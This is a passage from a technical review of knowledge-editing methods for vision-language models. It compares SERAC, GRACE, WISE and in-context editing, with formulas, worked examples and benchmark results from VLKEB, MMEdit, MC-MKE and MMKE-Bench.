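That line refers to "the picture" without identifying it. During the edit, the words refer to the photograph of Wichita Falls. If a user later shows a photograph of another city, they refer to that one instead, and the prompt now states that this city is Fort Smith. The model can see the new photograph, but the prompt doesn't identify the one the fact was about, so even a careful human reader couldn't tell which photographs the edit covers. A text edit avoids this problem by naming its subject.

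It is also unclear how far the demonstrations made up for this. Huang and colleagues print only one pattern, with a question and answer after "New Fact:" and another after "Prompt:". They do not mention update or retain demonstrations. If the same question appears in both lines, every demonstration is a copy demonstration. The results on GPT-J suggest that a prompt with only copy demonstrations would do badly on locality even without pictures.

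### SERAC: a classifier sends some queries to another model

SERAC puts the decision about scope in a component of its own. As *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* describes it, the system wraps the base model in three parts:

1. The edit cache stores each edit as text. For the running example it holds "Can you identify the location shown in the picture? Fort Smith".
2. The scope classifier $g$ takes a cached edit $z$ and a query $x$, and estimates the probability that the query is within the scope of the edit.
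3. The counterfactual model $h$ reads the edit and the query together and writes the answer that would be right if the edit were true.

With cached edits $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the classifier scores the query against all of them. Let $i^*$ be the edit with the highest score and $\beta = g(z_{i^*}, x)$ that score. The edited system then answers

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

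Suppose someone asks "Which city is featured in the image?" and the classifier gives the Fort Smith edit a score of 0.9. The counterfactual model then receives the edit and the question, and should answer "Fort Smith". The question about *Prison Break* might score 0.02, so the base model would answer as if there had been no edit.

Adding an edit requires no training, and in the text experiments each edit takes up about 3 kilobytes. The order of edits doesn't matter, because each one only adds an entry to the cache.

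The training happens beforehand, on a collection of sample edits. For each sample edit $z$, the collection supplies a query $x_{\text{in}}$ within its scope, with the right answer $y_{\text{in}}$, and a query $x_{\text{out}}$ outside it. The two models train separately, on the losses

$$\ell_g = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) + \log(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}}))\big], \qquad \ell_h = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_h(y_{\text{in}} \mid z, x_{\text{in}})\big]$$

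SERAC trains its scope classifier on queries both inside and outside an edit's scope, but it trains its counterfactual model only on queries inside that scope. The counterfactual model is therefore not trained to ignore an irrelevant edit.

This becomes visible when the classifier makes a mistake. On a test with hard questions, the counterfactual model was right on 98.7 percent of the difficult queries within scope, but on 12.3 percent of the easy and 4.2 percent of the difficult queries outside it. In text this did limited damage, because the classifier sent 96.7 percent of the difficult out-of-scope queries to the base model. It recognized only 85.5 percent of the difficult queries within scope, such as logical consequences of an edit.

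The classifier comes in two forms. One reads the edit and the query together, so every word of each can influence the other. The other form needs less computation. It converts each into a single vector and uses the negative squared distance between the vectors as the log-probability. Taken literally, this gives $g = e^{-d^2}$ for distance $d$, so the 0.5 rule accepts queries within a distance of about 0.83. A single vector can lose details. The paper's example is a pair of sentences that differ only in whether a country has had 105,000 or 111,000 deaths from coronavirus.

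A simpler design would retrieve the edit and put it in the base model's prompt. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* tested this too, with the same classifier, and edit success on the hard questions was 27.8 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for SERAC. But the base model was a T5 model fine-tuned to answer questions from its weights, and it probably had little training in using facts from a prompt. The gap could well be much smaller for a modern chat model.

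#### SERAC with pictures

Huang and colleagues trained the scope classifier from BERT, a text model, so it compares the wording of questions without using the image. For BLIP-2, the counterfactual model is a small OPT model, and they trained all 125 million of its parameters. For the other four vision-language models, it is a copy of the model's own 7-billion-parameter language model, and they trained one late layer.

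If a user asks "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" about a photograph of Paris, the classifier receives the same text as it would for Wichita Falls, so it must give the same score. A stricter threshold can't help, because any threshold that triggers the edit for Wichita Falls also triggers it for Paris. The query then goes to the counterfactual model, which has learned to follow whatever edit it gets. Huang and colleagues attribute SERAC's very low image locality to this misrouting.

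Edits that share a question cause a related problem. Suppose two edits in the cache use the same question, but one records that a photograph shows Fort Smith and the other that a different photograph shows Tulsa. The stored texts differ only in their answers, which contain no information about the current image, so the classifier has no sound basis for choosing between them.

### GRACE: a stored vector replaces one layer's output

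The picture does influence a vision-language model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. Comparing hidden states instead of words is therefore an obvious alternative. The SERAC experiments included a crude version of this as a baseline. It saved the average hidden state of each edit question and returned the saved answer whenever a new query's hidden state was close enough.

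Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, also compare hidden states, but what they store is a vector that the rest of the model processes as usual. GRACE attaches a codebook to one chosen layer $l$. Each entry has three main parts:

- The key $k_i$ is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model processed the edit.
- The value $v_i$ is a trained vector that takes the place of the layer's output.
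- The radius $\epsilon_i$ is the distance from the key within which the value applies.

An entry also records the answer it is meant to produce. When a query reaches the layer as hidden state $h^{l-1}$, GRACE finds the nearest key, with index $i^*$, and sets the output to

$$h^{l} = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } \lVert h^{l-1} - k_{i^*} \rVert < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ f^{l}(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

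where $f^l$ is the original layer.

To store the Fort Smith edit, GRACE runs the model on the photograph and question and saves the hidden state as the key. It starts with a random value and, with the model's weights frozen, trains it so that the later layers turn it into "Fort Smith". This training takes 100 gradient steps on the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the key and value together take up 8,192 numbers.

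In models that generate text, GRACE replaces only the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The later layers still run and can use the other tokens' hidden states through attention.

GRACE stores a learned value, which Hartvigsen and colleagues define as a vector that replaces a layer's output. The layer's weights stay unchanged. M3Bench, a later editing benchmark, describes this value correctly in its appendix, but its main text wrongly describes GRACE as storing modified layer weights.

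#### A lookup by hand

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the Fort Smith edit has the key $(2, 1)$. A second photograph of Wichita Falls gives the state $(2.5, 2.2)$, at distance $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.3$ from the key. A photograph of another city gives $(0.8, 2.6)$, at distance $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.6^2} = 2$.

| Query | Distance from key | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
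| Edited photograph | 0 | Stored value | Stored value | Stored value |
| Second photograph of Wichita Falls | 1.3 | Original layer | Stored value | Stored value |
| Photograph of another city | 2 | Original layer | Original layer | Stored value |

With the small radius, the edit works only for the exact photograph and question, while with the large one the model is likely to call the other city Fort Smith as well. With a radius of 1.5, the model answers all three queries correctly, but only because the second photograph of Wichita Falls happens to be closer to the key than the other city is. If the distances were reversed, no radius would work for all three. BalancEdit, a later codebook editor for vision-language models, tries to set a suitable radius for each edit.

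#### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

Each new entry starts with the same radius, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. When a new edit arrives, GRACE measures the distance $d$ from its hidden state to the nearest existing key, whose radius is $\epsilon$, and does one of three things:

1. If $d > \epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$, the two regions would not overlap, so GRACE adds a new entry.
2. If they would overlap and the existing entry already has the right answer, GRACE expands its radius to $\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$ and adds nothing.
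3. If they would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE splits the space. It adds a new entry and sets both radii to $d/2$.

In the example with radius 1.5, suppose someone edits the photograph of the other city to "Tulsa". The two keys are 2 apart, which is less than $1.5 + 1.5$, and their answers differ, so both radii shrink to 1. The second photograph of Wichita Falls, at distance 1.3, is now outside the Fort Smith region, and the model goes back to its original answer for it. The new edit has partly undone the older one without changing its key or value.

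If the new edit had also renamed the other city "Fort Smith", the existing entry's radius would have grown to 3. That entry would then have covered both edits, but also many photographs that nobody had asked to change.

Expansion can save a lot of space. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model needed only 137 keys. Another 1,392 corrections, each replacing a false sentence with a different true one, needed 1,341 keys because hardly any shared an answer.

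#### What the key would contain for a picture

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE only on text models. Extending it to images seems simple because the codebook needs only a hidden state. In LLaVA, the image vectors come before the question, so the last token's hidden state can contain information about the picture. GRACE can therefore give different answers to the same question about two photographs, which SERAC cannot do with a text-only classifier.

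How much the key reflects the picture depends on the layer. As with ROME, a key from an early layer may mostly reflect the wording of the question. In that case, a photograph of Paris with the original question could be closer to the key than a photograph of Wichita Falls with a reworded question.

### WISE: an edited copy of one weight matrix

GRACE trains a single vector for each edit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *WISE* that a vector tied to stored queries generalizes poorly and that training weights is better. They train copied weights to avoid damaging the model's existing knowledge.

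WISE copies the second matrix in one MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. Wang and colleagues call the original matrix $W$ the main memory and the copy $W_s$ the side memory. The MLP's intermediate vector for a query $x$ is written $a(x)$. The two matrices start out equal, and fine-tuning on the Fort Smith edit then changes $W_s$ and leaves $W$ alone.

#### The router

For each query, WISE has to choose between the two matrices. It computes how much the choice would matter:

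$$\Delta(x) = \lVert (W_s - W)\,a(x) \rVert_2$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the layer uses $W_s$. Otherwise it uses $W$.

The score is zero for every query before the first edit, and training raises it for inputs similar to the edit. The same quantity measured leakage in ROME. When the score is low, WISE treats the query as unrelated and uses $W$. A neighbour whose score exceeds the threshold gets the full effect of the edited matrix.

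Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily separate the scores of related and unrelated queries, so WISE adds a second loss. For an edit $x_e$ and an unrelated example $x_i$, it is

$$L_a = \max(0,\ \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\ \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i))\big)$$

The terms penalize an unrelated score above $\alpha$, an edit score below $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from SERAC's), and a gap of less than $\gamma$ between the two. For example, with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$, an unrelated score of 8 and an edit score of 15 give a loss of $3 + 5 + 3 = 11$. Scores of 4 and 21 give a loss of zero.

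The threshold $\epsilon$ is the lowest score among the edits made so far. If the Fort Smith edit scores 24 and the lowest-scoring edit scores 18, the threshold is 18. A reworded question about Fort Smith that scores 20 then goes to the side memory, and a photograph of another city that scores 7 goes to the main memory. Because all edits share one threshold, a single low-scoring edit can cause the router to send more inputs to the side memory, including inputs unrelated to that edit.

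The second loss, $L_a$, better protects answers to unrelated questions, but somewhat fewer edits succeed. When Wang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the text model LLaMA-2-7B, training WISE with $L_a$ raised locality from 0.72 to 1.00 and lowered reliability from 0.84 to 0.77.

The choice of layer also matters. In the same model, layers 0, 1 and 31 worked badly, with locality as low as 0.096, while layer 26 gave about 80 percent success and generalization with full locality. Wang and colleagues also train each edit with several short random texts that the model generates, to make the edit depend less on its exact context.

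#### Sharding and merging

Many edits in one matrix can interfere with each other, so WISE divides them into groups, called shards, and gives each shard its own copy of the side memory. A random mask limits training to a fraction $\rho$ of the weights in that copy.

Suppose there are 1,000 edits, two shards and $\rho = 0.2$, the best setting that Wang and colleagues found for two shards. Each shard holds 500 edits and changes a fifth of the weights. On average, 4 percent of the weights are in both masks, 32 percent are in only one, and 64 percent are in neither.

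A technique called Ties-Merge combines the copies. It works on the changes from the original matrix, and has three steps:

1. It sets small changes to zero.
2. For each weight, it picks a sign, positive or negative, for the combined change.
3. It averages the changes that have that sign and ignores the rest.

If two shards change a weight by $+0.4$ and $+0.2$, the merged change is $+0.3$. If the changes are $+0.4$ and $-0.1$ and both survive the first step, the merge keeps $+0.4$, and the second shard loses its change to that weight. Masks with a small overlap, of around 3 percent, worked best in the experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors for the merge.

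The merged side memory increases the number of parameters by 0.64 percent and the running time by about 3 percent, however many edits it holds. A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest score for each query.

Wang and colleagues tested only text models, so what follows about pictures is inference. A late layer's activation can reflect the picture, so the router could in principle distinguish two photographs paired with the same question. But training with $L_a$ teaches the router to reject only the kinds of unrelated examples in its training set. If those were all text questions, it probably wouldn't learn to distinguish a photograph of Wichita Falls from one of another city. MEND similarly needs picture questions in its training set to protect image locality.

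### How well does "non-parametric" describe these editors?

Papers often describe external editors as non-parametric, meaning that they store information and look it up when needed instead of encoding it in trained weights. The description fits IKE best because IKE trains nothing, although it uses a pretrained sentence encoder with about 20 million parameters. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* calls SERAC "semi-parametric", which is fair, because SERAC stores edits as text but two trained models determine how they are used. GRACE looks up its entries by distance, as a non-parametric method would, but learns each value by gradient descent.

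Calling WISE an external editor is misleading, because it stores the new facts in a trained weight matrix. If the router always selected that matrix, WISE would amount to fine-tuning one layer. It counts as external because the original matrix $W$ remains available and is still used for most queries, whereas LoRA's correction applies to every query. Adding the WISE changes to $W$ would remove the router's choice and most of the protection for unrelated questions.

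The label is therefore little help in predicting how an editor will behave on pictures. Knowing what determines whether an edit applies is more useful.

| Editor | What it trains | What it stores | What decides whether an edit applies | Does the decision use the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Some of the base weights, for each edit | The changed weights | Nothing separate: the changed weights act on every input that reaches them | No separate decision, though the picture can alter the size of the effect |
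| MEND | An editing network, before any edits | The changed weights | Nothing separate, as with fine-tuning | As with fine-tuning |
| ROME | One value vector for each edit, before solving for the weight change | One changed matrix | Nothing separate: the effect depends on the overlap between keys | No in the original, which edits text; in MultEdit, the key may reflect the picture |
| IKE | Nothing | The new fact and the demonstrations, as text | The base model, as it reads the prompt | The model sees the picture, but the new fact doesn't identify the edited one |
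| SERAC | A scope classifier and a counterfactual model, before any edits | The edits, as text | A classifier score of at least 0.5 | No, when the classifier is a text model such as BERT |
| GRACE | One value vector for each new entry | Keys, values, radii and answers | The distance from the hidden state to the nearest key | Yes, to the extent that the hidden state reflects the picture |
| WISE | A copy of one weight matrix | The edited copy and a threshold | How much the copy would change the layer's output | Yes, to the extent that the layer's activation reflects the picture |

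## Which editors score best when one fact is edited at a time?

No editor scores best on every metric, and the order changes from one benchmark to another. The best-known results come from VLKEB, the source of the Fort Smith example. On VLKEB, IKE usually does best on questions that depend on the edited fact, while MEND does the least damage to answers about other pictures. The generality scores are too close to rank the editors. Generality scores differ more on three other benchmarks, and IKE comes first on some of their tests and well behind on others. None of the four benchmarks includes GRACE or WISE.

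### The four benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit from visual questions and image captions on which BLIP-2 had done poorly. They used a language model to reword the questions. To test image generality, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make a second picture from a caption of the original. The caption may leave out the detail being edited. For example, if an edit corrects "ladder" to "barrier" and the caption mentions neither, the new picture may contain no barrier, which would make the edited answer wrong for that picture.

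For VLKEB, Huang and colleagues used real photographs instead. They searched for similar pairs with CLIP, a model that turns pictures into vectors, and checked by hand that each pair showed the same thing from different views. They replaced each name with that of an entity that shares many of the original's relations in a knowledge graph, so that a city becomes another city and an actor another actor. Of the 8,174 edits, 5,000 are for training editors such as MEND and SERAC, and 3,174 are for testing. The image-locality questions are meant to be hard, so they use images of things that resemble the edited ones and wording close to that of the edit questions.

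MC-MKE separates edits by the part of the fact that changes. Zhang and colleagues tested 920 edits to the link between a picture and an entity, 982 to a textual fact, and 982 to the combined fact that a user sees. They kept only facts that their test models already answered correctly, both in words and from a picture. The benchmark's consistency metric tests whether a change to one part of a fact carries over to the others.

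The edits in these three benchmarks have short answers, but *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each picture with a free-text description. One description explains how a football referee makes a certain gesture and what it means for the match. The test set has 955 edits about entities, 293 about subjects such as gestures, traffic signs and art styles, and 511 about a particular user's life, such as a pet or a favourite singer. A test question covers one detail of the description. The benchmark has no text-generality metric because the descriptions are free text.

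| Benchmark | Test edits | Second picture for image generality | Pictures for image locality | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEdit | 2,093 questions and 1,000 captions | A generated picture | General questions from the OK-VQA collection | Exact match and token accuracy |
| VLKEB | 3,174 | Another photograph of the same thing | Similar pictures of other things | Token accuracy |
| MC-MKE | 2,884 | Five web pictures of the same thing | Random pictures of other things | Exact match, with about 18 accepted names per answer |
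| MMKE-Bench | 1,759 | Another picture of the same thing | The same questions as VLKEB | Token accuracy |

### VLKEB results for LLaVA-1.5

Huang and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for single edits to LLaVA-1.5:

| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language layer | 99.59 | 99.43 | 99.31 | 86.34 | 29.24 | 30.23 |
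| Fine-tuning, connector | 99.80 | 99.12 | 97.55 | 99.99 | 18.79 | 54.43 |
| MEND | 99.54 | 99.21 | 99.52 | 99.36 | 90.14 | 40.39 |
| SERAC | 99.93 | 99.78 | 99.93 | 99.98 | 1.91 | 45.03 |
| IKE | 99.99 | 99.66 | 100.0 | 68.65 | 14.25 | 63.33 |

Language-layer fine-tuning, MEND, IKE and SERAC all exceed 99 percent on both forms of generality. The best and worst of them differ by 0.57 points on reworded questions and 0.69 points on new pictures, which is too little to support a ranking. For their sequential experiments, Huang and colleagues also tested each editor before any further edits. In that run, SERAC's text generality on the same model was 97.46 percent instead of 99.78, a larger difference than either gap between editors.

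High generality alone is also weak evidence of a good edit, because a model that answered "Fort Smith" to everything would get full marks for it. Image locality detects this failure by measuring how many answer tokens stay the same for similar pictures. MEND left 90.14 percent unchanged, compared with 14.25 percent for IKE and 1.91 percent for SERAC. After the Fort Smith edit, a model shown a different city will usually give the same answer as before the edit with MEND, and almost never with SERAC.

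The other four models show the same pattern. MEND's image locality ranges from 78.65 to 92.67 percent across all five, and no other editor exceeds 53 percent on any of them. IKE stays below 17 percent and SERAC below 5 percent.

The editors rank differently on text locality. SERAC, MEND and connector fine-tuning leave nearly all answers to unrelated text questions unchanged, while IKE changes almost a third of the answer tokens. SERAC's two locality scores are about 98 points apart, which is a good reason not to average them.

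### Portability on all five models

The editors differ more in portability than in generality. The table below shows their portability scores, starting with the unedited models as a baseline. The questions are one-hop, meaning that each needs one further fact about the new entity. "Vision side" means the connector in BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, and a late layer of the vision encoder in Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. Knowledge Editor is an older editor related to MEND. The last column is the unweighted average of the five scores.

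| Editor | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.72 | 38.36 | 40.38 | 34.32 | 44.25 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuning, language layer | 17.13 | 27.13 | 30.23 | 16.15 | 42.77 | 26.7 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 27.22 | 37.06 | 54.43 | 30.61 | 74.09 | 44.7 |
| Knowledge Editor | 34.73 | 48.06 | 48.62 | 42.10 | 46.82 | 44.1 |
| MEND | 28.80 | 40.09 | 40.39 | 32.35 | 37.68 | 35.9 |
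| IKE | 44.22 | 54.30 | 63.33 | 57.99 | 64.83 | 56.9 |
| SERAC | 15.25 | 49.22 | 45.03 | 38.22 | 48.52 | 39.2 |

IKE has the clearest advantage of any editor on VLKEB, beating the unedited model by 16 to 24 points in every case. It is the only external editor with this advantage. SERAC, which is also external, averages only about two points above the unedited model, and two weight-modifying editors have higher averages.

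MEND's average is slightly below the baseline. On LLaVA-1.5 it scores 40.39, but the unedited model scores 40.38, so MEND's score is not evidence that the edit carries over to two questions in five. Fine-tuning the language layer makes these answers worse on all five models.

SERAC's lowest score, on BLIP-2, probably comes from the small counterfactual model it uses there, which has 125 million parameters. A model that size may well follow the edit but be unable to identify the state Fort Smith is in.

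The main exception to IKE's lead is mPLUG-Owl2, where fine-tuning the vision encoder reaches 74.09 percent and IKE reaches 64.83. Fine-tuning also has better image locality (50.14 percent, compared with 16.59 for IKE), but it applies the new name to a second photograph only about 82 percent of the time, while IKE does so every time. Tuning a late encoder layer can't explain the result by itself, because doing the same in Qwen-VL left portability below the baseline.

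#### Longer chains of facts

VLKEB also has multi-hop questions, which need two, three or four further facts. An appendix lists the scores by number of hops. Its one-hop scores differ from those in the main results by up to 2.4 points, so small gaps in the table above mean little.

IKE's margin over the unedited baseline shrinks on all five models as the chains get longer. At four hops, the margin is 17.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 2.5 on MiniGPT-4. IKE no longer leads on MiniGPT-4, where it scores 44.61 percent and Knowledge Editor scores 50.01. It also trails vision-side tuning by two points on mPLUG-Owl2, and the two are less than a point apart on LLaVA-1.5.

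The unedited scores are also odd, because they rise from one hop to four on three of the five models (from 34.32 to 42.50 percent on Qwen-VL), although longer chains should be harder. This is probably because long chains often end in answers that many entities share. In one of the printed examples, the one-hop answer is "Chicago" and the four-hop answer is "Eastern Time Zone". A model that would answer "Central Time Zone" gets the first word wrong, but teacher forcing then gives it "Eastern", and it will probably predict "Time" and "Zone". If each word is one token, it scores 67 percent for a wrong answer.

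#### A second edit that contains the answer

Huang and colleagues also tried adding the missing fact. In their example, the first edit makes the model identify a man in a photograph as the actor Andre Braugher, and the second adds the fact that Braugher was born in Chicago. They then ask the model where the man in the photograph was born. On LLaVA-1.5, portability rose from 30.23 to 74.79 percent with language-layer fine-tuning, from 40.39 to 70.73 percent with MEND, and from 45.03 to 72.75 percent with SERAC.

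The second edit contains the answer, so a model can say "Chicago" without linking the photograph to Braugher. These gains therefore don't establish that the models combine the two edits. Huang and colleagues found that SERAC sometimes retrieved only the second edit. Models edited with fine-tuning or MEND could also be answering from the second edit alone.

### Results on the other three benchmarks

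On MMEdit, MEND carries edits over to reworded questions better than IKE in both models. It does the same for captions. The table gives text generality as exact match, with token accuracy in brackets:

| Task and model | IKE | SERAC | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions, BLIP-2 | 91.59 (93.93) | 99.90 (99.99) | 97.51 (98.80) |
| Visual questions, MiniGPT-4 | 94.40 (94.89) | 92.60 (95.06) | 95.40 (98.60) |
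| Captions, BLIP-2 | 69.40 (78.20) | 98.90 (99.91) | 78.10 (95.82) |
| Captions, MiniGPT-4 | 51.80 (81.60) | 74.60 (97.73) | 78.60 (96.08) |

IKE comes last of the three by exact match in three of the four rows, and by token accuracy in all of them. It loses the most accuracy on captions, which are longer than typical answers and so give the model more to reproduce. Cheng and colleagues report that the external editors generalized best to new pictures on MiniGPT-4's visual questions. They note that this came with low image locality, at 3.67 percent for IKE and 5.52 percent for SERAC, compared with 81.08 percent for MEND.

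IKE scores even lower on MC-MKE, but Zhang and colleagues tested a reduced form of it without demonstrations, because many vision-language models can't take several example pictures in one prompt. For edits that change which entity a picture shows, IKE gave the new answer to 68.26 percent of the edit questions on InstructBLIP and 47.61 percent on MiniGPT-v2. On reworded questions, it scored 76.33 percent on InstructBLIP, higher than for the original wording, and 25.24 percent on MiniGPT-v2. These differences suggest that IKE's scores depend heavily on the exact prompt. MEND's reliability also varies widely when it edits the language model, from 88.58 percent on InstructBLIP to 26.52 percent on MiniGPT-v2.

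SERAC does well on MC-MKE, but this version differs greatly from the one in VLKEB. Its classifier uses CLIP features, so it can take the picture into account. Its counterfactual model is a copy of the vision-language model with the language part fine-tuned on the edit. In effect, the classifier determines when to use a fine-tuned model, so the result is partly a result for fine-tuning. On InstructBLIP, SERAC and fine-tuning alone have the same reliability, 98.48 percent, but locality is 87.65 percent for SERAC and 0.03 percent for fine-tuning. SERAC's very low image locality on VLKEB therefore seems to come from the text-only classifier used there, not from SERAC's general design. However, MC-MKE's unrelated pictures are random, which makes them easier to tell apart than VLKEB's.

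#### Free-text edits

Du and colleagues partly justify their benchmark by pointing out that plain fine-tuning of LLaVA already scores close to 100 percent on VLKEB. (They give its image generality as 95.48 percent, which is Qwen-VL's score. LLaVA's is 99.31.) Scores on their own benchmark are much lower, so there is more room for editors to differ. These are the averages over the three kinds of edit for LLaVA-1.5:

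| Editor | Text reliability | Image reliability | Image generality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language layer | 53.75 | 48.54 | 48.45 | 18.03 | 22.94 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 35.68 | 43.42 | 41.37 | 10.49 | 29.60 |
| Knowledge Editor | 49.71 | 44.54 | 44.41 | 12.49 | 32.17 |
| MEND | 47.81 | 46.33 | 45.78 | 81.20 | 26.54 |
| IKE | 67.56 | 61.54 | 61.36 | 18.60 | 33.42 |
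| SERAC | 35.65 | 33.76 | 33.61 | 99.68 | 24.87 |

IKE leads on image generality by 13 points here, and it also comes first on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. This is the best evidence that in-context editing generalizes better to new pictures, but IKE's image reliability is higher by about the same amount, and nearly every editor scores about as well on a second picture as on the first. IKE's advantage therefore comes mostly from getting the model to use the description at all, rather than from helping it recognize the same thing in another photograph.

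IKE does less well on portability. Knowledge Editor beats it on BLIP-2 (16.09 percent versus 12.33) and MiniGPT-4 (25.40 versus 21.15), and is close behind on LLaVA-1.5. Du and colleagues conclude that editors that modify weights are better at applying an edit to new questions. Only Knowledge Editor's results support that conclusion, because fine-tuning and MEND score below IKE on all three models.

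SERAC's image locality is 99.68 percent here and 1.91 percent on VLKEB, although the test questions come from the same set. SERAC's classifier probably sent most queries here to the base model, which protects unrelated answers but also means that the edit has little effect. Du and colleagues suggest instead that SERAC retrieves edits accurately, but its text reliability is 35.65 percent, almost the same as the 35.68 percent for connector fine-tuning. The text-reliability questions have no picture, so tuning the connector can't change the answers, and 35.68 percent must be about what the unedited model scores. SERAC therefore seems to have left these answers unchanged.

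A second set of results fits this reading. In the baseline run for sequential editing, SERAC's image reliability on gestures, signs and similar subjects was 41.09 percent instead of 29.97, and its image locality was 34.53 percent instead of 99.98. One would expect both changes if the classifier had sent more queries to the counterfactual model.

### The effect of partial credit

VLKEB and MMKE-Bench report token accuracy, which can make a failed edit look half successful. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the vision side of MiniGPT-4, for example, token accuracy on reworded questions was 59.99 percent, but only 0.3 percent of the answers were completely right.

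Partial credit matters much less when scores are near 100 percent. If a model predicts every token of "Fort Smith" correctly under teacher forcing, it will also produce "Fort Smith" in ordinary generation, as long as it starts from the same prompt and always picks the most likely token. The correct tokens supplied by teacher forcing are the ones the model would have picked anyway. If answers have at most five tokens, any wrong token lowers an answer's score by at least 20 percentage points, so a token accuracy of 99.5 percent means that at least 97.5 percent of answers are entirely correct.

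This still doesn't show that the edit would work in normal use. The evaluator checks only as many tokens as the target has, so it would score "Fort Smith, or more likely Wichita Falls" as fully correct. The model may also reason before it answers, as in the library example from *CRANE*. If free generation lowers reliability as unevenly as it did for the text models in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the near-ties on VLKEB could become large gaps, and we can't tell from token accuracy which editors would lose the most reliability.

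Token accuracy is hardest to interpret in the middle of the scale, where all the portability scores fall. An average of 57 percent could mean that 57 percent of the answers are right, or that far fewer are right and many others share some tokens with the target. Comparing each score with the unedited model's removes some of this ambiguity, so IKE's average gain of 20 points is better evidence than its score.

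### Newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2023, such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. Later papers add new subjects and new editors, but they don't show whether the ranking holds on current models.

*Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison, testing nine editors on MMEdit after a single edit, though again on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-1.5's visual questions, the editors rank in almost the reverse of their order in VLKEB. IKE scored 50 percent on reliability and on both forms of generality, while MEND scored 95.53 percent on reliability and text generality and 83.79 percent on image generality. SERAC scored 90 percent on reliability but 60 percent on image generality.

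These figures need caution because many of the one-edit scores are round numbers, such as 50.00, 60.00 and 90.00, which suggests very few test cases. IKE's reliability of 50 percent is also hard to reconcile with its 99.99 percent for the same model on VLKEB, and may reflect a poor prompt more than a limit of in-context editing. IKE, SERAC and MEND all scored 100 percent on reliability and both forms of generality on BLIP-2.

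ScopeEdit, the editor Li and colleagues propose, changes the weights by adding two corrections to late layers of the language model. One is always active during an edit. A gate scales the other and opens only when the picture and the question produce internal vectors with similar directions and lengths. On visual questions, ScopeEdit scored 100 percent with both models on all five metrics, which did not include portability. If larger tests confirm this result, a weight-modifying editor can combine IKE's generality with better locality than MEND's.

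Li and colleagues also examined M-ORE, an earlier editor that changes the model's weights, on LLaVA-1.5. They looked only at edits that fully succeeded on the original question, and checked whether each scored at least 80 percent on both forms of generality and at least 95 percent on both forms of locality. Of these edits, 62.2 percent met both requirements, 28.6 percent didn't carry over well enough to new wordings or pictures, 7.2 percent changed too many unrelated answers, and 2 percent failed in both ways. An edit can therefore have perfect reliability and still affect too few related queries or too many unrelated ones. The edits came from a continuous stream, so earlier ones may have contributed to the failures.

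MedMKEB extends the tests to medicine, with 6,987 question-and-answer pairs and 13,060 images covering 16 kinds of medical task. Three medical experts reviewed the questions. Xu and colleagues tested editors on three medical models, including HuatuoGPT-Vision, but their general-purpose models were again BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether editors can handle a new subject than of whether they work on newer general-purpose models.

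*MMKU-Bench* (2026) uses newer models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It has more than 25,000 pieces of knowledge and over 49,000 images, with separate images for teaching and testing. About half of the items are facts that the model knew but that have since changed, and the rest are facts it never knew. *MMKU-Bench* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback tend to make models forget what they knew, while knowledge editing preserves general abilities better but has clear limits when updates continue. This result covers the editors as a group, so it doesn't show whether IKE still beats MEND on portability and loses to it on image locality.

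## Why do in-context and retrieval editors generalize so well on these tests?

On VLKEB, IKE and SERAC give the new answer to almost every reworded question and for almost every new picture. IKE also has the highest portability on four of the five models. This section tests four explanations:

1. The new answer is in the prompt when the model responds.
2. The test supplies the right edit with every query.
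3. SERAC decides whether an edit applies from the wording alone, and the image-generality test leaves the wording unchanged.
4. Demonstrations teach the model when to copy.

### The new answer is already in the prompt

After the Fort Smith edit, IKE's prompt contains the question "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" followed by "Fort Smith". The user then asks which state the location is in. The words "Fort Smith" enter the language model at its first layer, like any other text. Given only this name by the edit, the model can link it to "the location", use what it learned about Fort Smith in training, and answer "Arkansas".

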